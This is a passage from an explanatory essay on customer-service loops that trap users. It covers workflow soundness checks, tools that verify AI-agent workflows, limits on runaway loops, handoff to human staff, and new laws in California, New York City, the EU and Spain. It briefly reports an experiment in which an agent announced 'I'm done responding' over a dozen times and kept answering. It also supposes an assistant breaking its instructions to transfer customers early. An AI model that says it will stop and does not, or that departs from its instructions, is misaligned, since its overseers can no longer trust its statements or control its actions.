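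But the assistant may lack information that it can't get by reasoning. A thief might know everything about the account that its owner knows, and type the same words: "I've changed numbers and can't get the code." The assistant can't tell them apart from these messages alone, so if it lets in 90 percent of such owners, it also lets in 90 percent of such thieves. A better model might make more use of other clues, such as the device or the location, if the bank gives it access to them and the thief can't fake them. Otherwise, somebody has to get new evidence, for instance by looking at a passport.

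The assistant may also lack the authority or the means to act on what it knows. In another *Agents of Chaos* experiment, a researcher pressed Ash to make amends for a privacy violation by leaving the chat server. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times and then answered the next person who addressed it. It could not block messages or switch itself off. *Agents of Chaos* notes that "even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail here without a mute function". The bank's assistant would be similarly stuck if it fully understood the customer's problem but had no permission to change the number and no employee to pass the case to.

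Better models could make some loops harder to leave. In the earlier example of a loop with a rare exit, about 6 percent of customers got out. If they got out only because the assistant sometimes broke its instructions and transferred them too early, nobody would get out with a model that always followed those instructions.

Nakatsu and Wang (2026) tested a related situation in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*. A team of sales agents negotiated with a program that played a difficult buyer. At some point the buyer insisted that they follow a link to a confidentiality agreement, but their instructions forbade following it. The agents were right to refuse, but the buyer would then discuss nothing else. None of the five teams that relied on the model alone got a meeting with the buyer. All five did when the software detected the deadlock, erased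 the agents' record of the conversation and sent a message that Nakatsu and Wang had written in advance.

Nakatsu and Wang's comparison is biased toward the method, which their employer developed. The runs without the prepared message ended as soon as the software detected the deadlock, so those agents had no chance to try anything else. Nakatsu and Wang also knew the buyer's rules and had written the message to satisfy them. When they asked a model to write the message in five further runs, all five drafts failed an automatic check against those rules, although a second model had approved four of them. The agents didn't know what the buyer would accept, so people who did had to provide a way out of the deadlock.

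Better models are therefore likely to help most where users already have a way out of the loop. If the bank's branches can change a phone number and the assistant may refer customers to them, a good model will help it identify the right customers sooner and explain what to bring. But the assistant can only tell customers that the number can't be changed, however good its model is, if no one at the bank can change it.

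## Can a loop be found before anyone is caught in it?

A bank can find many loops without running its pipeline. It draws the pipeline as a workflow graph, with a node for each step and an arrow for each transition the rules permit, and has a program follow the arrows. The program can cover every route through the pipeline, which a tester cannot do. How many loops it finds depends on what the graph leaves out.

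### Soundness

Researchers have checked business processes in this way since the 1990s. Their usual standard is soundness, which Wil van der Aalst defined in 1997 and which the producer and its two suppliers met separately but not together. A process is sound if every case can finish from any point it reaches, no work is left over when it does, and every step can happen in at least one case.

*Soundness of Workflow Nets*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, illustrates it with a procedure for handling complaints. After registering a complaint, the company sends the customer a questionnaire and waits until the customer returns it or the time runs out. Meanwhile, the company processes the complaint and, if necessary, checks the result. If the check fails, it processes the complaint again. It archives the complaint once both branches have finished.

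This procedure is sound, but it would not be if the archive step kept waiting for the questionnaire after the time had run out, if the company archived the complaint while one branch was still running, or if the diagram contained a step that no arrow led to.

Soundness rules out deadlocks and loops with no exit, but it allows loops that cases rarely leave, because it requires only that a case can finish, not that it will. In a sound procedure, a complaint could fail its check a hundred times, as long as the next check might succeed.

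A program can always work out whether the process in an ordinary workflow diagram is sound. No program can do this for every diagram with more powerful features, such as a step that cancels work elsewhere in the process, but programs can still find many of the errors.

### How often real diagrams fail

Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues (2007), in *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model*, checked 604 process diagrams that SAP, a maker of business software, intended as a blueprint for companies installing its products. At least 34 (5.6 percent) contained errors. The test required only that each step belong to some run that ends properly, so a diagram could pass even if other runs got stuck.

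*On the Correlation between Process Model Metrics and Errors* (Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst, 2007) applied a stricter test to the same 604 diagrams and found errors in 126 of them. It also checked three other collections, all drawn by practitioners.

| Collection | Diagrams | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP blueprint | 604 | 126 | 20.9% |
| German service-sector project | 381 | 37 | 9.7% |
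| Austrian financial industry project | 935 | 31 | 3.3% |
| Three consulting companies | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| All | 2,003 | 215 | 10.7% |

Errors were most common in large diagrams. Correct diagrams had 18 elements on average, while faulty ones had 43, and more than half of the diagrams with at least 48 elements contained an error. Mendling and colleagues suspect that designers lose track of how the parts of a large diagram affect each other.

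Many of the SAP errors were mismatched junctions, where a process splits into two parallel branches and later treats them as alternatives. Others came from unwritten assumptions. One hiring procedure, for example, relies on each vacancy attracting exactly one applicant and deadlocks when several people apply.

These figures include errors of every kind, so they don't show how many of the diagrams contained a trapping loop. A faulty diagram also doesn't prove that anyone got stuck, because employees can often work around a mistake in it, although software following the same procedure usually can't.

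### A search for traps

A short algorithm finds every trap in a workflow graph:

1. Begin at the start, follow the arrows forward, and mark every step that a case can reach.
2. Begin at the exits, follow the arrows backward, and mark every step from which a case can reach an exit.
3. Report every step that has the first mark but not the second.

The search reports steps that a case can enter but from which it can never reach an exit. It is fast because it looks at each step and arrow only a few times. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) includes the search in a tool of the same name that checks the workflows of AI agents.

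In the locked-account example, the assistant leads to the identity check, which leads to "unlocked" and to settings, and settings leads back to the assistant. The search marks all four steps going forward from the assistant. Going backward from "unlocked", it marks the identity check, then the assistant, then settings. Every step has both marks, so the search reports nothing.

It misses the trap because the graph has an arrow from the identity check to "unlocked". The arrow belongs there because customers with a current phone number can take it, but the customer with the old number never can. The graph shows only that some customers can leave the loop from the identity check.

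The solution is to split each step into two versions, one for customers with a current number and one for customers with an old number. The arrow to "unlocked" now exists only in the first version, and the arrow from the identity check to settings exists only in the second.

| Step | Number on file | Can a customer get here? | Can a customer get from here to "unlocked"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Current | Yes | Yes |
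| Identity check | Current | Yes | Yes |
| Settings | Current | No | Yes |
| Unlocked | Current | Yes | Already there |
| Assistant | Old | Yes | **No** |
| Identity check | Old | Yes | **No** |
| Settings | Old | Yes | **No** |
| Unlocked | Old | No | Already there |

The search now reports the assistant, the identity check and settings for customers with an old number, which is exactly the loop.

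### Which facts to include

Every yes-or-no fact about the customer doubles the number of states. A pipeline with 20 steps and 10 such facts has 20 × 2^10, or 20,480 states, which a computer can search in moments. With 30 facts it has more than 21 billion. The forward search skips the many combinations that no customer can reach, but a large pipeline can still be too big to search completely.

The bank can also easily leave out the fact that matters. If nobody there thinks of outdated phone numbers, nobody will split the steps by whether a customer's number is outdated. When components follow fixed rules, the bank can find such facts by listing every condition in the rules, because a fact can affect where a fixed rule sends a customer only if the rule depends on it. In the example, the list would include "has the phone number on file" and "is logged in".

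That method doesn't work for a language model, which can react to anything a customer writes. If the search treated all of the model's choices as possible, a single arrow from the assistant to a branch would be enough for it to pass the whole loop, even if the assistant almost never sent anyone there. Alternatively, the search could approve a model's step only if every choice leads toward an exit. That would catch the loop, but it would also flag harmless ones, such as an assistant asking a customer to rephrase a question, which could in principle repeat forever.

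Even a complete search for loops with no exit will miss a loop that has an exit customers rarely take. To find that kind of loop, the bank would need to know how often customers follow each arrow, which it can learn only from records of real cases or from a simulation.

### Checking agents' workflows

Many developers build AI agents with a *framework*, a software package in which they write out the steps of a workflow and the permitted transitions. The graph is then already in the code. Agentproof extracts it automatically from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks that:

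- a case can get from the start to every exit
- every step that a case can reach leads to an exit (the search above)
- every step except an exit has an arrow out of it
- every arrow out of a routing step has a condition
- the workflow includes a human reviewer, if the company requires one
- every step that uses tools names them

Xavier and colleagues tried Agentproof on 18 workflows and found structural defects in five of them, which they report as 27 percent. Two had dead ends. In one, an agent drafted replies to ordinary emails, but no arrow led from the drafting step to the sending step. Only one of the five defects was an endless loop, in which several agents took turns brainstorming with no way to stop.

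Xavier and colleagues wrote all 18 workflows and put the defects in deliberately, so the 27 percent mainly reflects how many defects they chose to include. It is not an estimate of how many real workflows are defective. The workflows were also small, with 5 to 12 steps each.

They also compared ten random runs of each workflow with a check of every route. One workflow let an agent draft an email without a human review afterward. None of its ten random runs took that route, but the full check found it.

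Agentproof treats every conditional arrow as open, including arrows that no real case could take. Xavier and colleagues point out that this can cause false alarms about forbidden actions on routes that never happen. It also makes the tool miss a trap when the only apparent way out is an arrow that the customer can't take. Agentproof would therefore pass the locked-account graph as first drawn.

Developers could catch the loop with a different kind of Agentproof rule, which requires that after one event, a second event happen before the first can happen again. The bank could require that after a locked-out customer reaches the assistant, the account be unlocked before the customer reaches the assistant again. The route through the identity check and settings breaks this rule, so the tool would report it without needing any information about phone numbers. This rule would cause more false alarms,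 because it also forbids a second visit by someone who mistyped a code and would have succeeded the next time.

### Bugs from real projects

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, began by collecting 861 bug reports from developers about 13 frameworks. They classified 783 as workflow bugs, in which the fault lies in how the steps fit together. About a quarter of these were visible in the graph alone, while the rest depended on how a step behaves. For example, two agents may write to the same field at the same time, and one result silently overwrites the other.

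The main example from Chen and colleagues is a runaway loop with three agents. The first does research, the second analyzes it, and the third verifies the analysis but always sends the work back to the second. Each agent does a sensible job, and the framework accepts the workflow without an error, but no arrow leads from either of the last two agents to the end. Chen and colleagues say that a single run cost $47,000 before anyone noticed, when it should have cost at most $50. Their only source is a 2025 blog post by G. Anhaia, so the amount is anecdotal. The defect is real, though, and the backward search would find it immediately.

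Chen and colleagues built a tool called APSIS that adds information to the graph, such as which inputs a step requires and how a shared field combines two results. They tested it on 135 faulty workflows from the reports and the repaired version of each. APSIS flagged 84 percent of the faulty workflows and 8 percent of the repaired ones, and 91 percent of the workflows it flagged were faulty.

Other methods did much worse. The frameworks' own checks accepted all 135 faulty workflows. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4), asked to look for the same kinds of bugs, found 77 to 88 percent of the faulty workflows but also flagged 49 to 67 percent of the repaired ones. Newer models may be better at this.

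The extra information mattered most for workflows that stall or run forever. APSIS found 24 percent of these using the graph alone and 81 percent when it also had information about how the steps behave. For instance, a step with an arrow leading into it may never start because one of its required inputs never arrives.

In everyday use, fewer than 91 percent of APSIS's warnings would be right, because half of the workflows in the test were faulty, which is unlikely at a typical company. Suppose a company has 1,000 workflows and 50 are faulty. At the same rates, APSIS would flag 42 of the faulty ones (84 percent of 50) and 76 of the others (8 percent of 950). Only 42 of its 118 warnings, or 36 percent, would be right. APSIS may still be worthwhile, since a developer can check 118 workflows more easily than 1,000.

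The 84 percent also applies only to certain bugs. Chen and colleagues included a bug report in the test only if the bug's cause was visible in the workflow before it ran, they could reproduce the bug, and the framework's maintainers had accepted a fix. These criteria excluded bugs that appear only in conversation with a real customer.

APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 open-source projects. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. These bugs are the best evidence that such tools are useful, because nobody had planted them. Five involved workflows that stall or never end. In one, the software was meant to stop after an agent had failed a certain number of times, but the count restarted whenever the software set the agent up again, so it never reached the limit. The count of requests for a human in the Rho-Bank example fails in the same way. Another loop could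 end only when a language model signaled that it was finished.

Chen and colleagues neither cite Agentproof nor compare APSIS with it. They write that, to their knowledge, no existing tool checks the logic of an agent workflow before it runs, although Agentproof had appeared eight months earlier, in March 2026. Both tools can read LangGraph and AutoGen workflows, so they could be compared. Until they are, there is no way to tell how much APSIS adds to Agentproof's simpler checks.

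APSIS has two weaknesses for customer service. Like Agentproof, it treats every branch of a routing step as possible, so it would probably accept the locked-account loop too. It also counts any step that waits for a human as an end point. This makes sense for a workflow that pauses until somebody approves a payment, but each of the dozen Amazon representatives who couldn't help Henry Dickson would also count as an end point.

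### Programs generated from one plan

A developer can write one plan for all the agents and have software generate each agent's program from it, instead of checking the agents after they are written. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes a language for such plans and a system, ZipperGen, that runs them. A message sequence chart is a standard diagram of communication, with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message.

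In the first ZipperGen example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a human should review it. If so, the reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator. Either way, an executor carries out the plan and sends the result to the orchestrator, which writes the final summary. The developer describes the whole workflow in one text, and ZipperGen divides it into a separate program for each of the four participants.

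Two features of the language prevent deadlock. Every message in the plan has a sender and a receiver, so when ZipperGen gives one agent an instruction to send, it gives another a matching instruction to receive. Each decision also belongs to one participant, whose program sends the result to every participant it affects. Without that message, the orchestrator could wait forever for a critique if the planner had skipped the review.

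In this system, two agents can't get stuck waiting for each other to send the first message, because the plan has to put one message before the other. Bollig and colleagues proved that every unfinished run can still be completed, and checked the proof by computer. The proof holds whatever the language models write, because it concerns only who sends messages to whom and in what order.

But it doesn't rule out livelock, because Bollig and colleagues assume that every loop in the plan eventually ends. In their language, the locked-account pipeline would be a loop that repeats while the account is locked. ZipperGen would generate three programs that never deadlock, but the customer with the old number would still loop forever. In the proof, an unfinished run can be completed if the account is unlocked on the next pass, just as the first version of the graph had an arrow to "unlocked".

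A developer can limit how many times a loop repeats. In another of their examples, two models exchange opinions on a medical diagnosis until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. If they still disagree, the result is "unknown", which would count as an exit if the user receives it as a final answer or a doctor takes over.

The method also works when a language model writes the plan at run time, as long as the plan is in the same language. ZipperGen checks the plan before running it and, by default, doesn't allow loops. Bollig and colleagues asked six models for plans that divide an arithmetic problem among three calculators. Three of the models never produced a valid plan. The other three produced 28 valid plans, all of which ran to the end, but six of these gave the wrong answer because the agents, though correctly coordinated, did the wrong calculation.

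### Proofs that assume each step works

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, go further and try to prove that each step receives what it needs, using Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Each step in a workflow gets a contract specifying what must be true before it begins and what will be true after it ends. Lean then checks whether the earlier steps guarantee everything each later step requires.

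This can reveal handoffs that lose information. In one programming workflow, an agent had to verify a repair using evidence from an earlier step, but it couldn't see that evidence because each step ran in a separate conversation. The steps were in the right order, so a diagram of the workflow would have looked fine. Letting the steps share their conversation history raised GPT-5.2's success rate on 50 hard programming problems from 52 to 62 percent.

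Under this method, the bank in the locked-account example would have to state that the identity check needs a current phone number. No earlier step supplies one, so the proof would fail at the point where the customer gets stuck. The bank could make the proof succeed by declaring that every customer starts with a current number. That assumption would be false, but it would be written down where a reviewer could object to it.

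The proofs assume that if a step has what it needs, the language model can do what its contract promises. Wang and colleagues call this assumption LLMExec, and it is often reasonable for a short task. But if the assistant's contract says it will send locked-out customers to the right department, the Lean proof assumes that it can. The assistant may still misread the customer, because the proof only covers how the steps fit together. Wang and colleagues therefore added a separate check of completed runs to find the step that broke its contract, which helps to repair the workflow after a failure.

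The contracts can also be wrong, because a language model writes them from the instructions for each step. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors, or about 2.5 percent. Correcting them didn't change whether any of the 12 workflows passed. But 34 of the 36 were conditions that were too weak, mostly about what a step needs before it begins. Such an error could hide the locked-account loop, because if the contract for the settings page guarantees a current number but doesn't require a login, the proof succeeds.

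Workflows that passed did perform better. Wang and colleagues had a model write 40 workflows for each of two kinds of task, then picked three that passed and three that failed and ran them with five models. On programming problems, the passing workflows succeeded 58 percent of the time and the failing ones 43 percent. On questions about AI research papers, they succeeded 37 and 28 percent of the time. With so few workflows, other differences between them may explain some of the gap, but repairing the specific defect also helped in the cases the researchers tried. Most runs on the research questions failed even when the workflow passed, so proving that the steps fit together falls far short of guaranteeing success.

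### Pipelines that nobody can draw in advance

All of these methods need a workflow to examine. An agent that decides what to do next after each reply has no complete workflow until it has finished. Xavier and colleagues warn that if a framework adds agents or changes the transitions during a run, the earlier check no longer applies and needs repeating. APSIS reads only the connections that exist before the run. ZipperGen can handle a plan made at run time because the planner has to finish writing it before the agents start. It can't help with an agent that makes no plan, and it treats each call to a language model as a single step, whatever happens inside.

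Another company's components cause a different problem, because the bank can't see their rules. The bank can draw the phone company as a single box with one arrow in and one arrow out. If it assumes every texted code arrives, the search will miss customers whose phone service has been cut off. If it assumes codes may never arrive, the search will report a trap wherever the only way forward is a texted code. That warning is correct, but it applies to so many ordinary login pages that a company may well ignore it.

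The companies could agree on a public workflow, as van der Aalst and Weske proposed, with an explicit message for "this number is no longer in service". This is feasible for a manufacturer and its two suppliers, but much harder for all the websites that send login codes and all the phone and email providers that deliver them. Each website that shut out Mark after he lost his Google account could have drawn an arrow from "send code" to "logged in", which would have been correct for nearly all of its users but not for him.

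## How can someone already in a loop get out?

Some loops will get past every pre-launch check, so engineers also build limits that stop a running loop when a count, such as the number of steps or replies, gets too high.

### Limits that stop a loop

Each internet packet carries a number that routers count down, often from 64 and never from more than 255. When it reaches zero, the router discards the packet and normally returns a "time exceeded" message, so the sending computer can detect the loss and try something else.

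RFC 3834, a technical standard Keith Moore wrote in 2004, sets rules for automatic email replies. Each automatic reply should carry a label marking it as automatic, and other programs should not automatically reply to labeled messages. This would have ended Heddaya's exchange between two absent people after a single reply. A vacation program should also wait several days before sending the same message to the same person again, and the recommended default is a week. That rule still works when the other program omits the label.

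Amazon has a similar safeguard for Lambda, a service that runs small programs in response to events. A customer may write a program that takes a message from a queue and by mistake puts its result back in the same queue, which starts the program again. Lambda tracks the chain of events that led to each run. After about 16 runs in one chain, it stops the next one and notifies the account owner. When Amazon introduced the safeguard in 2023, it covered only loops through Lambda and two of Amazon's messaging services, so it missed loops that also went through a database.

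Agent frameworks limit how many steps a run can take. LangGraph's default limit was 25 steps for a long time. When a run reaches the limit, LangGraph ends it with an error, while CrewAI makes the agent stop and give the best answer it has.

| System | What it counts | What happens at the limit | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet packet | Routers passed | A router discards the packet | Usually the sending computer |
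| Vacation reply | Replies to one person in a week | The program sends nothing | Nobody |
| Lambda | Runs that trace back to one event | Amazon stops the next run | The account owner |
| LangGraph | Steps in one run | The run ends with an error | The program that started the run |
| CrewAI | An agent's attempts at one task | The agent gives its best answer so far | Possibly nobody |

All of these limits protect the people who pay for the computers or have to read the email, but they do much less for a person who needs something from the process. If the bank in the locked-account example set a limit of ten steps, the customer with the old number would see a message like "Something went wrong, please try again later". Trying again would put them at the start of the same loop, with the counter back at zero. A forced answer such as "You can update your phone number in settings" could be even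 worse, because it looks like real advice.

A limit stops the loop, but the user is still stuck unless reaching the limit transfers the case to someone who can settle it.

### What a useful transfer needs

The bank first needs to count requests by account. Whenever someone asks about a locked account, by chat or by phone, the bank adds one to that account's count without showing the number to anyone outside. A shared count is needed because the bank's assistant starts afresh in every conversation, before it knows who is typing, and the phone line may keep a separate count. A thief could drive up the count too, but an employee would then ask to see a passport.

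The bank also has to choose the limit. As before, 50,000 of the bank's ten million customers get locked out each month, and 1,000 of them have an old number on file. Suppose that 10 percent of the other 49,000 fail on each pass, for instance because they mistype the code, and that 30 percent of the people who fail give up before the next pass. Suppose each transfer takes an employee 20 minutes and an employee works 160 hours a month.

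| Transfer after | Customers transferred | Of these, with an old number | Customers with an old number who gave up first | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failed pass | 5,900 | 1,000 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 failed passes | 1,043 | 700 | 300 | 2 |
| 3 failed passes | 514 | 490 | 510 | 1 |

With a limit of three, nearly every transfer is necessary, but more than half of the trapped customers never reach the limit. With a limit of one, the bank reaches all of them but needs ten more employees than with a limit of two. Once somebody has noticed that being locked out and having lost the number together cause a loop, the bank could do better by transferring customers as soon as they report both problems, but it still needs the counter for loops that nobody has noticed.

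The employee who takes over also needs the history of the case, which should include what the customer has tried and what they lack. Without it, the employee will probably suggest the settings page first. The bank can send the history to the employee without showing it in the chat window, where a stranger using the customer's name could read it.

Finally, the employee needs authority to override the rule that blocked the customer, or a quick way to reach a colleague who has it. If the employee can't reverse a charge or reach anyone who can, Brinsa writes, "The company simply staffed the dead end." The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow thinks this is usual. In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (2026), he argues that call-center workers have to follow scripts that almost never lead to help and that companies employ them mainly so that customers have someone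 to get angry at. He gives no figures, but his description fits the dozen Amazon representatives who kept sending Henry Dickson the same link.

Companies have good reason to be careful with this authority, because thieves also phone help desks. In 2025 the cleaning-products company Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, alleging that Cognizant's staff had reset passwords for a hacker without checking who was calling. Clorox estimated the damage at about $380 million. An employee who can override a code therefore needs other evidence of identity, such as a passport shown at a branch. A bank can also require a second employee's approval, or write to the customer's home address and wait a few days before changing the number, which is annoying but still gets the customer out of the loop.

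PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a human into the customer service products they sell, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This saves the bank money on each transfer, but Zendesk earns more when its software doesn't transfer the customer. A bank that buys on these terms would do well to set the limit itself.

### How customers respond to a chatbot that comes first

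Customers tend to avoid trying a chatbot before a human employee, even when it would save them time. Suppose a chatbot takes 2 minutes and solves 60 percent of problems, while the wait for an employee is 10 minutes. Trying the chatbot first takes 2 minutes if it works and 12 if it doesn't, or 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6 minutes on average.

In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Evgeny Kagan, Brett Hathaway and Maqbool Dada report a series of online experiments that gave people choices of this kind. Participants used the chatbot more when it performed better, but still less than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. One cause was what the researchers call gatekeeper aversion, a dislike of any process in which an imperfect first stage may pass people on to a second one. Participants also disliked algorithms themselves, which made the effect stronger.

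Surveys give a similar impression. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The figure comes from the company's own article about chatbots, and respondents didn't have to act on their answers, so the experiments are better evidence.

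Participants in the experiments knew that the second stage existed and that it would help them, but a bank's customers often know neither. Someone who has been stuck before may reasonably expect the chatbot to take far more than 2 minutes, and so may ask for a human even when the chatbot could have answered the question. A reliable way out could therefore make customers more willing to try the chatbot, although these experiments don't test that directly.

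### Laws about disclosure

Laws differ in how much they help a customer who is stuck. The weakest only require a company to disclose that its chatbot is a chatbot. Legislators in 37 US states have introduced more than 120 chatbot bills, according to a count that Sundaram cites, and those that have passed mostly concern disclosure and child safety.

Farrington (2026), in *NYC Proposes Rule To End AI Chatbot Doom Loops*, points out that Maine and Utah both require businesses to disclose their use of AI in some cases. Maine's 2025 law applies when a company uses a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Utah's requires most businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI only if the customer clearly asks. Disclosure under either law could tell a customer in the locked-account loop that the assistant is software, which they probably knew,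 but it would not unlock the account.

### California's 15 minutes

California's AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it on September 28, 2026. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, such a business must let customers ask for a human during business hours with an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request. It must then make a "good faith effort" to do one of two things:

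- connect the customer with a human within 15 minutes
- give the customer an appointment, within one business day, at which a human will call or connect with them

After the customer has reached a human, the business must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and their total under an hour, including the time in "escalation queues". These limits allow for the fact that the first employee may have to pass the case on, but they apply only to the waiting. The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service for the business, and does not require that person to be able to settle anything. If the bank's employee answers after three minutes and recommends the settings page, the bank has complied. Dickson's twelve conversations with Amazon would have been lawful too, as long as the representatives answered quickly.

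The law also leaves out many of the people who get stuck. It doesn't cover free services with optional paid upgrades, such as an ordinary Google account, so it wouldn't have helped Mark, the father who lost his, even though he lives in San Francisco. It defines a customer as a California resident and determines residence by the address on the customer's account. That definition is hard to apply to someone who, like one person who complained to the CFPB, received a debt notice from a company where they have no account.

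Doctorow complains that the law exempts "the worst offenders", including phone companies, utilities, hospitals and credit reporting agencies. The law does exempt credit reporting agencies and hospitals, including hospital billing. The exemption for utilities is narrower than he suggests. It applies to phone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules, and the text doesn't mention gas or electricity companies.

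Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. A business meets the good faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so an hour-long wait doesn't by itself prove a violation. Doctorow adds that Californians may not record a call without the other side's consent, which makes it harder to gather evidence.

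Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who introduced the bill in January, it originally required a connection within five minutes. Another version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed, had the 15-minute limit but also required businesses to estimate the wait and let customers choose between text, email and phone. Neither requirement is in the final text.

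### New York City's proposed rule

The rule that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed on October 20, 2026 comes closer to describing a loop. Under the draft, which Brinsa describes in detail, a business that promises customer service may not repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them irrelevant or wrong information. Doing so would be a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice. The ban covers what happens to the customer over several steps, so a bank couldn't defend itself merely by showing that each component followed its own rule. It could still argue that it hadn't acted unreasonably, since every rule in the locked-account example has a good reason.

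Under the draft, a business that uses an automated system without offering a way to reach a person would also be presumed to be breaking the rule, though it could try to prove otherwise. Reaching a person should take a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", and the business should estimate the wait. If nobody is available or the wait is unreasonably long, the business may choose one of seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address or a callback within a stated time. Old-fashioned phone menus count as automated systems, so a company can't avoid the rule by using simpler software. The law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* confirms that phone menus count under the part of the rule that requires disclosure.

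None of the alternatives has to lead to someone with authority. A contact form that sends an automatic reply linking to the settings page might satisfy this part of the rule, though it could violate the ban on repeated unhelpful answers.

Unlike the other laws discussed here, the draft would require businesses to count, at least once a year, both the automated interactions that resolved a customer's problem without a human taking over and the repeat visits by customers who had used the system less than 72 hours earlier. A customer stuck in the locked-account loop would add to the repeat-visit count on every lap after the first, but the count would miss customers who gave up after one try. As Brinsa points out, the required records would show whether a customer reached a person but not whether that person fixed the problem.

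A business would have to compensate the customers it harmed and pay a fine of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. How strongly this deters businesses depends on how the city counts violations. A faulty menu that traps a thousand customers would lead to about $3.5 million in fines if each customer counts as a separate violation, but $525 if the menu counts as a single violation.

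The rule isn't in force. The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19, and on November 17 the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) still listed the rule as a proposal open to comments from companies. According to Sundaram, when it takes effect depends partly on how many comments the city receives, and companies will then have a transition period. The city needs the rule because, as WilmerHale explains, it can't challenge a practice as unconscionable until it finishes a lengthy rulemaking process. A bill introduced in November would remove that requirement.

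### Europe

The European Union's Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, for instance on a bank's website. Member states have had to apply it since June 19, 2026. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots, the consumer has a right to human intervention before signing the contract and, "in justified cases", afterward. This right is part of an article on explaining contracts, so it helps someone who can't tell from a chatbot what a loan will cost. It's unclear whether a locked account is a justified case, and the directive doesn't require the person who intervenes to have any power over the account.

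The same directive does require an exit for one kind of request. Consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, and a company that sells through a website or app must now provide a button for doing so. The customer presses the button, confirms, and receives an acknowledgment. Nobody at the company has to approve the withdrawal, so no chatbot or employee can send the customer elsewhere. This works because the customer already has the right to withdraw and has to prove very little. It wouldn't work for the old phone number, because a button that anyone could press would let thieves in.

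European data protection law gives people another right to human intervention when a company makes an important decision about them entirely by machine, and it lets them contest that decision. But a customer in a trapping loop generally has no decision to contest.

Spain goes further with Law 10/2025 on customer service, which took effect at the end of December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as water, energy and phone lines. Customers can ask for a person, and companies must normally answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes. More importantly for someone in a loop, companies must resolve complaints within 15 working days. Either a correction or a refusal with reasons would get the customer out of the loop. Merely sending a link to the page that failed would not resolve the complaint, so whether the deadline helps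 will depend on how strictly the authorities interpret "resolve".

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What a stuck customer can demand | Does it require an exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, Utah | In force | In some cases, to be told that the chatbot is software | No |
| California | Starts January 1, 2027 | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment | No |
| New York City | Proposed | A one-step route to a person, or an alternative | No, but it forbids repeated unhelpful answers |
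| EU directive | Applies since June 2026 | A person to explain a financial contract; a button to withdraw | Only for withdrawals |
| Spain | Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt | A person; a resolution within 15 working days | Yes, if "resolve" excludes sending the customer back |

### When two companies are involved

These laws work best when a single company runs the pipeline. California's law covers contractors, because an agent can be "an employee, contractor, or representative" of the business. A bank that hires another company to answer its phones is still responsible for the wait. New York City's draft would also prevent a business from defending itself by blaming the technology it used, and Utah already has a similar provision for generative AI.

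A loop between two independent companies is harder to escape. In one of the complaints to the CFPB, a mortgage company couldn't obtain a credit report because it was apparently frozen, while the customer's account showed that it wasn't. California's law would require the mortgage company, if it is large enough, to put the customer through to a person, but that person could truthfully say that only the credit reporting agency can fix the freeze. The agency is exempt from the law. Even without the exemption, each company could comply by having an employee refer the customer to the other.

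EU payment law has a better solution for unauthorized online payments made through an intermediary that instructs the customer's bank to send the money. The bank must normally refund the customer at once, even if the intermediary was at fault, and can then recover the money from the intermediary. The customer has to deal only with the bank, and the two companies settle who was to blame between themselves.

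A similar rule for lockouts could make each company responsible for the account it controls. When Mark lost his phone number and email, the websites that shut him out couldn't make Google restore them, but each controlled its own login and could have accepted other proof of who he was. The rule would be harder to apply to the frozen credit report, since the mortgage company has no authority over the agency's file. There the law would have to name the company that must take the case and pursue it with the other, which none of the laws in the table does.

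### What businesses object to

Business groups fought California's bill mainly over its cost and its time limits. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, and ten other associations wrote to legislators in April, warning that companies might need dozens of call centers with hundreds or thousands of workers and would have to raise prices or lay off other staff to pay for them. The letter contains no estimate of the cost per company. It was about an earlier version of the bill, which appeared to require phone support from every covered business and limited waits to 5 minutes at a time and 10 minutes in total.

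CalChamber also argued that time limits lead to worse decisions. Its best example is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer and wants to transfer a pension. The employee has to check the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, and may hand the money to a fraudster if they hurry. The letter also pointed out that customers often can't prove their identity by phone without uploading documents, and that recorded calls fill up with sensitive information.

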